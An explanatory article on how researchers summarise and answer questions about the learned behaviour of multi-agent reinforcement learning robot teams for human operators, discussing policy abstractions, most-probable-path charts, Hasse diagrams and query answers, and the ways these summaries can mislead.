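# Explanations of robot teams as decision support for human operators in safety-critical work

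## The operator, the robot team and what explanations are said to do

Explanations of robot teams are short accounts, in charts or plain sentences, of what a group of robots tends to do and under what conditions. Researchers build them for the operator, who supervises the team and can redirect it, overrule it or take over. Operators need them because the robots learned their behaviour by trial and error, so no engineer wrote down a plan that the operator could look up. The research is part of explainable AI, which tries to make automated decisions understandable to people, and has so far mostly concerned simulated rescue missions, warehouses and similar tasks.

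Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe a typical case. Several robots work through a disaster site, and an operator in the field has to decide which task is urgent and where to send help. A program called an explainer collects data on what the robots are doing and gives the operator an overview of which robots do which tasks, with whom and in what order. The operator can also ask it questions, such as why two robots are leaving a task alone. According to the paper, this information lets the operator make "informed decisions". The scenario is a motivating example. In the experiments, the robots were simulated agents on a grid, and participants answered survey questions about them without running a mission.

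Kayla Boggess and Lu Feng did this work at the University of Virginia with Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University. In an earlier paper, *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022), they describe a mission small enough to follow by hand. A drone and two ground vehicles must rescue a victim, clear an obstacle and put out a fire. The rescue requires the drone and one ground vehicle together, and clearing the obstacle requires both ground vehicles. Any of the three robots can fight the fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it.

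### What the robots have learned

An agent is a robot or program that chooses its own actions. Its policy is a learned rule that gives the probability of each available action in a given situation, so the agent may act differently in the same situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward when something goes well, and adjusts its policy to earn more. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way in each other's presence.

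In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023), an agent earns a positive reward only when it completes a task, and agents that complete a task together each earn one at the same time. The agents learn during training how to divide the work, without being told who should team up with whom. Training could run to 400 million steps in the 2026 experiments.

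A trained team can run in two ways. Under centralised execution, one joint policy uses the whole team's situation to pick an action for every agent. Under decentralised execution, each agent has its own policy and acts on what it can observe, which in the simulated rescue missions of 2026 meant the neighbouring grid cells. Designers favour the decentralised form where communication is poor or the team is large. They can train the agents with full information and restrict them to local observations afterwards, or train each agent separately, with the others as part of its environment. Boggess and colleagues cover both.

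In the rescue scenario, poor radio links are a reason to choose decentralised execution, but they can also make it hard to collect each robot's record of what it has done, which a live explainer needs. Summaries prepared in advance from simulated missions avoid this problem, but they describe the team's usual behaviour and will miss anything unusual about the current mission.

### Why the operator cannot simply look

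A modern policy is usually a neural network, which contains a great many numbers that are not labelled with recognisable concepts such as "fire" or "victim". Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state that most trained models of this kind are hard to interpret, and that models built to be readable from the start have limited ability to handle complex tasks or interactions between agents.

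Writing the policy out as a list of situations and actions does not help either, because if one robot can be in *k* situations, *N* robots can be in *k*^*N* joint situations. On a six-by-six grid, one robot can be in 36 places. If robots may share a cell, three robots have 46,656 possible arrangements and five have more than 60 million, not counting which fires are out and which victims are safe. Joint actions multiply in the same way, so three robots with five actions each have 125 combinations at every step.

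For the small mission with the drone, Boggess and colleagues reduced the trained policy to a map built on six yes-or-no features, such as whether a robot has detected the victim. The map still had 63 states and 577 transitions between them. A four-robot version had 732 states and a five-robot version had 839, so the growth is less regular than the formula suggests, perhaps because a trained team visits few of the situations open to it. Even so, Boggess and colleagues judged a map with hundreds of states and transitions too complex for people to understand.

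The remaining option is to watch the robots or replay their logs. This is slow, and it can be misleading when execution is decentralised. Each robot records its own tasks and the robots share no clock, so the operator may not be able to tell from the logs whether the fire went out before or after another pair of robots cleared the obstacle.

### Summaries and answers

Researchers have responded with two kinds of explanation. One, a policy summary, briefly describes which tasks the whole team tends to do, which robots do them, and in what order. For the small mission, it is a three-column chart showing the drone and one ground vehicle rescuing the victim, then the two ground vehicles removing the obstacle, and finally the drone fighting the fire. This is the most probable course of events under the policy, and the robots may do something else on a given day.

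A query-based explanation answers one question about the team. The 2022 methods handle questions such as when the drone rescues the victim, why the ground vehicles are not removing the obstacle in the current state, or what the drone does after detecting the victim. In 2023, Boggess and colleagues added support for questions about the order of tasks, such as why two robots do not clear the obstacle before one of them fights the fire alone.

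Boggess and colleagues suggest that users of a summary might adjust their own workflow to the order in which the robots will complete tasks. Answers to questions are meant to help users understand particular decisions, track down faulty behaviour and correct their mental model of how the system works. An operator needs only the time to read a summary, but to ask a question they must also have noticed something odd and know how to ask about it.

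### From an explanation to a better decision

Suppose the fire in the small mission begins to spread. For the summary chart to help, the operator must first find time to read it and understand the order of the tasks, which is victim, obstacle, fire. The operator can then predict that no robot will reach the fire until both ground vehicles have cleared the way. That prediction must change a decision, for example by leading the operator to send a human crew round the wall at once. The new decision must also be better than the one the operator would have made without the chart, either because it is less likely to be wrong or because it comes sooner.

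The case for explaining robot teams to operators depends on every step in this chain, and any step can fail. An operator may understand the chart perfectly and still be surprised when the robots depart from their most probable course. Another may predict correctly what the robots will do but have no crew to send, and a third may use the chart to reach the right decision two minutes too late. An explanation can therefore be accurate and well understood without making the mission safer, so it matters which steps each paper makes claims about.

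### Where the claims come from

The idea of explaining decisions that involve many agents goes back to *AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (Kraus, Azaria and colleagues, 2019), a paper for the 2020 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In one of its examples, a ridesharing service puts Bob in a taxi with Alice and drops Alice off first, and Bob is annoyed and wants to know why. A good explanation makes him more satisfied with the decision and is careful about what it reveals about Alice. The difficulty is that the people involved have conflicting preferences, so the paper has little to do with operators. Kraus and colleagues expressly excluded scheduling tasks to machines from their definition because they considered it a single-agent problem.

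Robots that share one goal have no such conflict. Still, in 2022 Boggess and colleagues cited this work and a survey of explainable planning to support the view that explanations improve transparency, raise satisfaction and help people and agents collaborate. An explanation given to a passenger like Bob is meant to help him accept the decision willingly. But an operator's job includes rejecting what the robots are doing when necessary, and it is not obvious that a more satisfied operator does that job better.

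The claims about understanding and prediction are the most direct. The 2022 study set out to test whether people understood the robots' behaviour, and in 2023 Boggess and colleagues proposed explanations as a way to reconcile what the team does with what the user expected. The claim that this helps operators make decisions has much less support. In the 2026 paper's rescue scenario, making decisions is something the operator "can" do with the information, and the paper leaves building explanations into interactive human-agent systems to future work.

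In *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a dissertation from April 2025, Boggess writes that teams that function as black boxes "can cause user misunderstanding and misuse" because users do not always know when or why the agents act. The dissertation's abstract does not define misuse, which in research on automation means relying on a system where one should not. The abstract implies but does not state that if opacity causes misuse, explanations should reduce it. That is plausible for an operator who relies on the team out of ignorance of its limits, but less so for one who would take a fluent explanation as a further reason to rely on it.

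Boggess has described the aim differently elsewhere. An abstract on the page *Kayla Boggess*, from the University of Virginia Link Lab, where the research took place, lists dissatisfaction alongside misunderstanding and misuse as problems to prevent. AIhub's *Interview with Kayla Boggess* (2025) gives the goals as transparency, user trust and collaboration, and does not mention misuse. Building trust can conflict with preventing misuse, because people who misuse a system often trust it too much already.

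*CE-MRS* (2024), which comes from outside this group, claims more directly that its explanations make people significantly better at identifying and solving errors in the system. Its method is for teams of robots whose assignments come from a planning program rather than a learned policy. The user proposes an alternative plan and learns whether it is feasible and how it compares on measures such as time. Finding and solving errors is much closer to an operator's work than answering a question about what a robot will do next.

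Boggess, Kraus and Feng do not claim in any of their three papers on robot teams that explanations make operators decide faster in general. Many of the times they report measure how long the computer took to produce a summary or an answer. In their 2022 paper, they note that watching an animation can take longer than "a quick glance at the chart". In 2026, Boggess and colleagues found that response times with their summaries were comparable to those with the baseline method, and faster in some cases. The plainest statement about speed is a goal in Boggess (2025), *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a two-page conference abstract with the same title as the dissertation. Boggess proposes using language models to condense long explanations in order to lower cognitive load and "decrease response time".

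Feng and Kraus did co-author an explicit claim about speed, but in a different setting. In *ADESSE*, Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people to play a taxi driver advised by a single program. The players took about a quarter less time to choose their actions with the new explanations than with the baseline, which showed them five separate heat maps at each step. Both sets of trials included explanations, so the result shows that a compact explanation is quicker to use than a sprawling one, but not whether either is quicker than no explanation. The players also earned somewhat more with the new explanations, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

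The most recent test with a learned policy provides little support for the claim. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play a cooperative cooking game with one trained agent, some of whom received live messages about what the agent was trying to do. The messages had no significant effect on performance, although players who received them tended to improve faster.

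## How a team's learned policy is turned into a summary

A program makes a policy summary from records of simulated missions, without looking inside the neural network. It needs only the situation the robots were in at each step, the actions they took and the situation that followed, which is why Boggess and colleagues could present their 2022 method as independent of how a team learned. A summary made this way describes what the robots do but not why they do it.

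If a team has one joint policy, the program looks for the most probable course of the whole mission. If the robots have separate policies, the program first has to work out from their separate logs which events came before others.

### Features and the policy abstraction

The raw records are too detailed for useful counts, because two runs of the same mission seldom put every robot in the same cell at the same step, and most joint situations would appear only once. The program therefore describes each situation by a few yes-or-no features, which a person must choose beforehand. In the small mission, six features record whether a robot has detected each of the three tasks and whether it has completed each one. A robot can detect a task only from a neighbouring cell, so a ground vehicle on the far side of the wall gets a "no" for detecting the fire.

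Six yes-or-no answers for each of three robots give the team eighteen answers, which allow 262,144 combinations. The trained team reached only 63 of these, and they form the states of its map, which Boggess and colleagues call a policy abstraction.

The program finds the transitions between states by counting. Each recorded step consists of a situation, a joint action and the next situation. The program replaces both situations with their states on the map and adds one to the count for that transition. If the team passed through a state 200 times, and on 50 of those visits took a particular joint action and arrived in a particular next state, that transition gets a probability of 0.25. The small mission has 577 transitions, about nine for each state.

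A summary of what the team usually does needs each transition's share of all visits to a state, as in the example of 50 out of 200. The map is a Markov decision process, however, and textbook definitions of that give the probability of the next state once the agents have chosen an action. Under such a definition, a joint action that the team takes on one visit in a hundred would get a probability of 1 if its result is certain, and the map would not show that the action is rare. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) defines the transitions of a similar map as shares of all visits. Boggess and colleagues (2022) mention only "frequency counting", and Boggess and colleagues (2023) write the transition function in its textbook form, so anyone who rebuilds the method should check in the code which total the program divides by.

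Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced maps of this kind for single agents and acknowledged their limitations. The probability on a transition is an average over all the situations that share a state, so it may be wrong for any particular one. To predict several steps ahead, they also assumed that the next state depends only on the present one, which ignores any history the features don't capture. They tested the predictions on an artificial manufacturing task with 32,768 states. The predicted actions were consistently right when the result of every action was certain, but when chance played a part, accuracy fell gradually as the predictions reached further ahead.

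Merging situations can produce a route on the map that no robot team ever took. Suppose a drone with a full battery rescues the victim and goes on to the fire, while a drone with a low battery takes a detour to the victim and then returns to base. If no feature records the battery, the map will contain a route in which the drone takes the detour and then fights the fire. Each step of that route happened in some run, but no run contained the whole route. Boggess and colleagues call their abstraction "sound" because every transition with a non-zero probability corresponds to at least one sampled decision. That guarantee applies only to single steps, not to complete routes.

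### How much depends on the choice of features

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measured the effect of the feature list in a cooperative cooking game. They built a map from 1,500 recorded episodes of a trained agent, then had a substitute agent play by drawing its actions from the map's probabilities. If the features capture what the trained agent responds to, the substitute should earn about as much reward as the trained agent.

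The smallest of their four lists covered what the agent was holding, the state of the cooking pots and the best next move towards each item. The larger lists added what the partner was holding, the direction in which the partner stood, or both. In the simplest kitchen, one pair of agents earned about 251 points on average. For one of these agents, the gap between the original and the substitute was 61 points with the smallest list, 35 with the partner's item added, 25 with the partner's direction added instead, and 7 with both. In another kitchen, the lists that included the partner's direction closed the gap, while the two without it left a gap of 108 points, which was the pair's entire reward, so the substitute apparently earned nothing.

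Longer feature lists did not always help. For a different agent in a third kitchen, the gap was 7.6 points with all four lists, and the extra features only made the map bigger. The large gaps, however, came from missing information about the partner, and a summary of a team could have the same problem. The features in the rescue mission cover every robot's progress on its tasks, but they record a robot's location only when it is next to a task.

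Features that matter only on rare occasions are easy to leave out, and an overall quality score may not reveal the omission. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues show this with an imaginary traffic light that is yellow about half the time, red 45% of the time and green 5%. The agent is rewarded for moving up on green and penalised for moving up on red, and it has learned to move up on green and never otherwise. A map whose only feature is "green or not" captures this. A map whose only feature is "red or not" mixes green with yellow, so it would show the agent moving up on about one in eleven of the occasions when the light is not red. Yet the second map scores better on a common measure of how uncertain a map leaves the agent's actions (0.71 against 0.89, where lower is better), because green is too rare to count for much in the average. A designer of a rescue team who left out a gas alarm could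 likewise get a map that scores well but averages the robots' behaviour during an alarm into their ordinary behaviour.

Software can help choose the features. Topin and Veloso's method first groups situations by the action the agent takes, then repeatedly splits the groups on whichever feature makes the most difference to the agent's expected reward, and stops when no remaining feature makes more than a small difference. Someone still has to supply the candidate features, and the method needs the agent's own estimate of future reward. Other programs create the features themselves by finding cut-off points in the data. This can produce features such as "sugar high" and "sugar low" (an example from Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues), with an arbitrary line between them.

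### The most probable path

The 2022 method summarizes the map by finding the most probable route from the start of the mission to the completion of every task. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. The program gives each transition a length of −log *p*, where *p* is its probability. A certain transition has length 0, one with a probability of 0.5 has length 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has length 4.6. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the shortest route is also the most probable. The program finds this route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that works outwards from the start and always extends the shortest route found so far. This is safe because no length is negative.

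In the small mission the most probable path has eight states. The program walks along it and notes each point at which a robot completes a task. Robots that earn a reward for the same task at the same step count as having done it together. Steps at which nobody completes anything drop out. What remains is the three-column chart of victim, obstacle and fire, with one row for each robot. (The paper's list of results gives this case a chart of two columns, which may be a slip.)

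The reduction is just as strong for larger teams. The four-robot rescue map shrank to a path of 23 states and a chart of four columns. A food-gathering game with nine agents went from 482 states and 5,841 transitions to a path of 13 states and a chart of two columns. The chart for 19 warehouse robots also had two columns, but its 19 rows are too many for an operator to take in at a glance. A laptop with 8 GB of memory produced each of these charts in under a second.

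### A chart that most runs do not follow

The most probable path can hide how a team usually begins, as invented figures for the small mission show. Suppose the team clears the obstacle first in 60% of runs and rescues the victim first in the other 40%. After clearing the obstacle, it is equally likely to turn to the victim or to the fire. After rescuing the victim, it clears the obstacle, and then the drone fights the fire in 90% of cases and a ground vehicle does so in the rest. The most probable path therefore starts with the rescue and occurs in 36% of runs, although most runs start with clearing the obstacle.

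| Course of the mission | Probability | Length |
|---|---|---|
| X: obstacle, victim, fire | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1.20 |
| X: obstacle, fire, victim | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Y: victim, obstacle, fire (drone) | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1.02 |
| Y: victim, obstacle, fire (ground vehicle) | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 3.22 |

The shortest route goes through Y, so the chart shows the victim first, then the obstacle, then the drone at the fire. The summary is sound, and no other single course is more probable. But 64% of runs differ from it, and in 60% of all runs the team does not start with the victim. Unless the chart gives the probability of the course it shows, an operator could not tell it from one that describes 95% of runs. In 2023 Boggess and colleagues described such a chart as a summary of "one possible execution" of the policy.

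The 2022 algorithm picks the most probable route and draws its chart, which may not be the most probable chart. Each course in the table has only one route, but on a real map many routes can lead to the same chart, because the chart does not show when a robot detected a task or which moves it made on the way. Suppose one chart comes from a single route with a probability of 0.10, and another from ten routes with a probability of 0.05 each. The algorithm would draw the first chart, which describes 10% of runs, instead of the second, which describes 50%.

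A simple remedy is to draw a chart for every recorded run, count the identical charts, and print the most common one with its share of the runs. In 2026 Boggess and colleagues did something close to this for teams with separate policies, showing people the three most frequent summaries from 100 runs with the share of runs under each.

Another approach is to report only what happens in every run. In *TLdR*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2020) look for "policy landmarks", which are facts that become true in every run under the policy, together with any order among them that always holds. In their example, a travel assistant reduces a plan with many branches for delays and missed connections to a station, a shuttle stop, the airport, a gate and boarding. To find landmarks, the program turns the policy into a simpler planning problem in which each action achieves everything it might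 achieve and no fact becomes false once it is true. Any fact that every solution to the simpler problem needs is also necessary in the real one, so the landmarks the method finds are genuine, though it may miss some.

In the invented rescue figures, the three tasks are landmarks because the team always completes them, and the only order common to all four courses is the obstacle before the fire. This summary contains less than the chart, but it is true in every run, and it is what an operator needs to know when deciding whether to send a crew round the wall to a spreading fire. The method requires a model of how the environment behaves and a policy written out state by state, neither of which is available for a neural network on a large task. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest applying it to a simplified map like that of Topin and Veloso, but this would bring back the errors that merging causes.

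*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists landmarks among several kinds of policy summary. Others consist of a few sample runs that show an agent's strengths and weaknesses, or of "critical states", in which the situation strongly influences what the agent does. Critical states would be useful to an operator alongside the chart, which cannot mark the moment when a mission could either succeed or fail.

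### Robots without a shared clock

Separate logs provide no joint record from which to build a map of the team, so the 2026 method works from the logs directly. The program uses the rewards each robot received to list the tasks that robot completed, in order. The logs have no common clock, so the program can link the lists only through shared tasks. If two robots both report the same task, the program assumes they completed it together, at the same moment.

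The result is a partial order, which gives the sequence for only some pairs of tasks. Boggess and colleagues draw it as a Hasse diagram. Each node is a task, labelled with the robots that did it, and each arrow points from an earlier task to a later one. The diagram leaves out any arrow that a reader could infer from the others.

Take four robots and three tasks, where A is clearing an obstacle, B is fighting a fire and C is rescuing a victim. Robot 1 did A. Robot 2 did A and then C. Robot 3 did B, and robot 4 did C. The program begins with an empty start node and goes through the robots one at a time:

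- Robot 1: it creates a node for A, labels it with robot 1 and draws an arrow from the start to A.
- Robot 2: A already exists, so it adds robot 2 to the label. It then creates C and draws an arrow from A to C.
- Robot 3: it creates B and draws an arrow from the start to B.
- Robot 4: C already exists, so it adds robot 4 to the label. Since C is the first task in robot 4's list, it also draws an arrow from the start to C.

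In the last step, called transitive reduction, the program removes every arrow whose two ends are also connected by a longer route. It removes the arrow from the start to C because the route through A already leads there. Three arrows remain: start to A, A to C, and start to B.

The operator can now see that robots 1 and 2 cleared the obstacle before robots 2 and 4 rescued the victim. Robot 3's fire has no fixed place in this order. It may have gone out before the obstacle was clear, after the rescue, or in between, and the operator can't tell which from the logs. Boggess and colleagues turn the diagram into a table of who did which task and a written list of ordering rules, so the operator does not have to read arrows. The user studies test whether people understand these displays.

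The order of A and C comes entirely from robot 2's log. If poor radio contact had kept that log from arriving, the program would have drawn all three tasks as unordered, although the robots had done the same things. For large missions, Boggess and colleagues propose limiting the summary to some of the robots, such as those near the operator. This can also lose the order of tasks, because an omitted robot may be the only link between two included robots.

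### What the guarantee covers

Boggess and colleagues prove that the algorithm always produces a diagram that is "correct" and "complete". A diagram is correct if, on every route through it, each robot's tasks appear in the order the robot did them. It is complete if, for every robot, some route contains all of that robot's tasks in order. The example diagram meets both conditions. The route from the start through A to C contains everything robots 1, 2 and 4 did, and the route to B contains everything robot 3 did.

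The graph preserves the order of each robot's tasks. The program draws an arrow from each task in a robot's list to the next, so the list forms a route. Transitive reduction removes an arrow only if another route joins the same two nodes, so the tasks stay connected in sequence. A route with the tasks in the wrong order would need arrows that contradict the robot's own list.

The theorem relates the diagram to the robots' log of one completed run. It does not cover the next run, in which the same policies may divide the work differently. An arrow also does not show that one task depends on another. Robot 2 cleared the obstacle before it rescued the victim, perhaps because the obstacle blocked the way, or perhaps only because it was closer. An operator who reads the arrow as a rule could wrongly conclude that a rescue is impossible until the obstacle is cleared.

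The algorithm also cannot represent a task that happens more than once. It identifies each node by the name of its task, so if robot 1 checks a staircase early in the mission and robot 3 checks it again an hour later, the diagram will show them checking it together. A designer would have to give each repetition its own name for tasks such as patrols, inspections and deliveries to the same shelf, though not for one-time tasks such as rescuing a particular victim.

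### One diagram for each run

Boggess and colleagues compared the size of their diagrams with a baseline adapted from a method for single agents. The baseline draws one graph for each robot, containing every sequence of tasks that the robot followed in 100 runs, and places the graphs side by side. These are the results for the largest setting of each kind, with robots that had trained together and then acted separately:

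| Setting | Robots | Tasks | Nodes in one Hasse diagram | Average arrows | Nodes in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7.88 | 534 |
| Food gathering | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10.83 | 723 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 1,274 |
| Pressure plates and doors | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 265 |

The difference between 8 and 534 nodes overstates the diagram's advantage, because a Hasse diagram describes one run and the baseline describes 100. The diagram's size also follows from its design, which always has one node for each task plus the start. One hundred diagrams of the search-and-rescue mission contain 800 nodes, more than the baseline, and the same is true in the other three settings. The diagram does better at showing all the robots in one picture. Readers of the baseline have to compare nine graphs to work out how the robots cooperate, and the most likely sequences for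 the individual robots may not combine into anything the team often does together.

In the warehouse setting, which Boggess and colleagues describe as highly asynchronous, a diagram has 20 nodes and 19 arrows. That is the fewest arrows that can connect all the nodes, so strands of tasks that separate never rejoin. Having so few arrows keeps the diagram small, but it gives the operator little information about how one robot's work relates to another's.

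The main weakness of a summary based on single runs was clear in search and rescue, where 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. To describe likely future behaviour, Boggess and colleagues suggest simulating many runs and reporting a representative diagram, such as the most frequent. When every diagram occurs once, none is the most frequent, and whichever one the operator sees represents 1% of the runs. Boggess and colleagues see a sign of regular structure in the fact that the 100 diagrams had only six different numbers of arrows. But two diagrams with eight arrows each can give the rescue to different robots and put the tasks in a different order, which is what an operator wants to know.

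Combining the runs would be more useful than choosing one. For each pair of tasks, a program could count how often the logs show one before the other and how often the order is unclear. An operator could then read, for example, that the obstacle came before the rescue in 94 of 100 runs and that the order was unclear in the other six. The 2026 summaries do not do this, but the same paper's method for answering questions combines many diagrams and uses the word "may" for conditions it cannot confirm.

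Pooling would also separate two kinds of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. Two tasks are unordered in a Hasse diagram because the logs of one run do not show which came first, whereas they are unordered in a set of policy landmarks because the order changes from run to run. An operator can sometimes resolve uncertainty about the past by radioing robot 3 or a colleague on site to ask whether the fire is already out, but asking cannot resolve uncertainty about what the robots have not yet decided.

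### Rare behaviour and small grids

A summary can include only behaviour that appeared in the simulations. If a team does something dangerous in one run out of a hundred, there is about a 37% chance that 100 independent runs will not show it. Even if the behaviour appears, the most probable path and the most frequent diagram will both leave it out, because they show what is typical. In 2023 Boggess and colleagues acknowledged that the policy abstraction "does not necessarily capture all possible agent behaviors". Their method of that year therefore runs extra simulations before it reports that a sequence of tasks is impossible, starting from the situations that come closest to that sequence. The summaries have no such step, and adding one is harder because there is no particular question to direct the search.

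The simulated grids were also small, and those in the 2022 survey measured only three by six and six by six cells. Computing the summaries took little time, so it probably does not limit size, but training does for at least some methods. In 2026 Boggess and colleagues also tried robots that had trained separately. Training did not converge in the larger food-gathering and warehouse settings, so they reported results for five robots and five tasks in one case and three robots and four tasks in the other.

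A simulator also keeps perfect logs. It gives a reward the moment a task is complete, and the summary program uses that signal to identify which robots did which task. A real robot in a smoke-filled building gets no reward for putting out a fire. Other software has to determine from camera and heat readings that the fire is out, and any error carries over into the summary. The diagram will still be correct and complete in the theorem's sense, because the theorem compares it only with the log.

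Lists of completed tasks also leave out what happens between the tasks. Two robots that block each other in a doorway for several minutes and then finish their work would produce the same chart as two that never met. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead looks for such problems by comparing what the individual policies predict will happen next and checking for disagreement. If one robot's policy predicts that its partner will wait, while the partner's policy predicts that the partner will go first, the test could reveal the conflict before either robot reaches the door.

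## How an operator's questions about the team are answered

A policy summary covers a whole mission, so it leaves out most of what an operator might want to know about a single moment. In 2022, Boggess and colleagues answered "when", "why not" and "what" questions about such moments with the same map of yes-or-no features they used for the summary. They adapted a method that Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah published in 2017 for explaining a single robot.

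### The shortest formula

To answer a question such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?", the program sorts the states on the map into those in which the drone rescues the victim and those in which it doesn't. It then looks for the shortest combination of features that is true of every state in the first group and none in the second.

Two features are enough to show how this works. Suppose the map recorded only whether the drone detects the victim and whether it detects the fire:

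| Drone detects the victim | Drone detects the fire | Drone rescues the victim |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | no |

The full answer is that the drone rescues the victim when it detects both the victim and the fire, or when it detects the victim but no fire. These two cases differ only in whether the drone detects the fire, so the program can drop the fire from the answer. A sentence template then turns the remaining condition into "The drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim."

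The Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical formulas, does this for any number of features. It repeatedly merges pairs of descriptions that differ in a single feature until no more can be merged. Then it picks the smallest set of the remaining descriptions that covers every state in the first group. In the small mission, the rescue needs the drone and one of two ground vehicles, so no single description covers all cases. The answer is that the drone and the first ground vehicle both detect the victim, or the drone and the second one do.

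A state goes into the first group if the team performed the action there at least once. So a state where the drone rescues the victim on one visit in a hundred counts the same as a state where it always does. An operator who reads "the drone rescues the victim when..." will probably expect a rescue whenever the conditions hold, but the method shows only that a rescue is possible.

### The relevance filter

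When Boggess and colleagues applied this procedure directly to a team, the answers were long and irrelevant. The unfiltered answer to the drone question was that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and the first ground vehicle does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and that vehicle does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue, and the answer does not mention that a second robot is needed.

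Their remedy is a filter based on facts that a person supplies in advance, mainly which tasks need which robots. For the rescue, the filter keeps only the two features about the victim. It also puts a state in the first group only if the drone and one of the ground vehicles perform the rescue together, so the answer shows that they need to cooperate.

The filter also makes the calculation much shorter. Three robots with six features each give the algorithm 18 yes-or-no variables, and keeping only two features per robot reduces that to six. The worst-case work grows with 3^*n* / ln *n*, where *n* is the number of variables, so it falls from about 134 million units to about 400. In tests on a laptop, the unfiltered program took 72 milliseconds to answer the three-robot "when" question, and the filtered one took 1.2. The unfiltered program did not finish within an hour on "when" or "why not"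 questions about four search-and-rescue robots, and it also timed out with nine food-gathering robots and with 19 warehouse robots. The filtered program answered the "when" question about the four rescue robots in 31 milliseconds. Its slowest answer, to a "when" question about the 19 warehouse robots, took 3.9 seconds.

Even filtered answers can be long. The answer to a "when" question for five search-and-rescue robots had ten clauses, and an operator would have to read through them to find the one that applies.

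The filter can also hide the behaviour an operator most needs to know about. Suppose the team has learned, for no good reason, to leave the victim until the obstacle is gone. Someone has declared the obstacle irrelevant to rescues, so the answer can't mention it. Or suppose two drones have found a way to carry out the rescue without a ground vehicle. That combination isn't on the permitted list, so the program treats the states where they do this as having no rescue. An operator who asks a question because the robots are behaving oddly would then get an answer based partly on what the designer expected them to do.

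### "Why not" and "what"

For a "why not" question, the first group contains only the current state, and the second contains the states in which the robots perform the action. The shortest formula that separates the two groups describes what is currently missing. In one example from the 2022 survey, robots 1 and 2 do not remove an obstacle because neither detects it.

Whether the answer is complete depends on how the program treats combinations of features that the trained team never reached. The team reaches few of the possible combinations, so most belong to neither group. Programmers commonly let the algorithm count these whichever way gives the shorter formula. In the obstacle example, suppose the robots remove the obstacle only when both detect it, and the team never reached a state in which just one of them does. The shortest formula that separates "neither detects it" from "both detect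 it" is then "robot 1 does not detect the obstacle". That is true but incomplete, and an operator who sent only robot 1 to the obstacle would find that the team still does not remove it. If the program instead counts unseen combinations as ones that don't fit the current state, the answer is longer but safer, because it has to mention both robots, as the example in the survey does.

The program answers "what" questions without a formula, by collecting all states in which the condition holds and counting what the robots did there. Without the filter, the answer to "What does the drone do when it detects the victim?" was that it can rescue the victim, move or wait. The filtered version keeps only the actions relevant to the condition, picks the most frequent and answers that the drone is "most likely to rescue the victim". This answer leaves out how likely the rescue is, so a rescue in 95%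 of cases and one in 40% could produce the same sentence, although the program has the counts and could print them.

For questions about several robots, the program picks the most frequent action for each one separately, so the answer can describe something the robots never do together. For example, if two robots usually take turns holding a door while the other goes through, the most frequent action of both might be to hold the door.

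### "May" conditions for robots without a shared clock

Teams whose robots run separate policies have no joint map for looking up answers, so Boggess and colleagues answer an operator's questions from a collection of Hasse diagrams, one for each simulated run.

In the earlier example, robots 1 and 2 clear an obstacle (task A), robot 3 fights a fire (task B), and robots 2 and 4 rescue a victim (task C). The operator asks when robots 2 and 4 do task C. In each diagram where this pair did task C, the program finds the node for C and follows the arrows in both directions. It reaches A, so A is known to come before C. No route connects B with C, so the program adds B to a list of uncertain conditions for that run (the paper's "uncertainty dictionary").

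The program then turns the nodes into rows of yes-or-no features and looks for the shortest formula as before. It counts uncertain features as true so that it does not miss a possible requirement. The sentence template uses "must" for the certain conditions and "may" for the uncertain ones. In this example, robots 2 and 4 must complete task C, task A must be complete, and task B may need to be complete. The conditions on the robots repeat the question, so the operator learns only about tasks A and B.

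The firm fact is worded too strongly, because the template turns the order in the logs into a requirement. The "may" can't be resolved by more runs of the same kind. If no chain of shared tasks links the fire to the rescue, their order stays unknown. But the program could record times in a simulation, and a single run in which the robots finished the rescue while the fire was still burning would prove that the rescue doesn't require putting out the fire first. The method discards timing even when it prepares answers from simulations, to match conditions in the field, where timing is missing.

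"Why not" questions are answered the same way. When an operator asks why robots 2 and 4 do not do C when only A is complete, the answer is that B may need to be complete. The true reason could be that robot 4 is still on its way, but the method can't give that reason because it compares only completed tasks.

The "when" answers were more useful for some kinds of work than for others. These are the numbers of conditions in the answers for the largest settings, with robots that had trained together. The baseline applies Hayes and Shah's method to each robot separately, joins the results, and states every condition as certain.

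| Setting | Robots | Tasks | "Must" conditions | "May" conditions | Baseline conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Food gathering | 9 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates and doors | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

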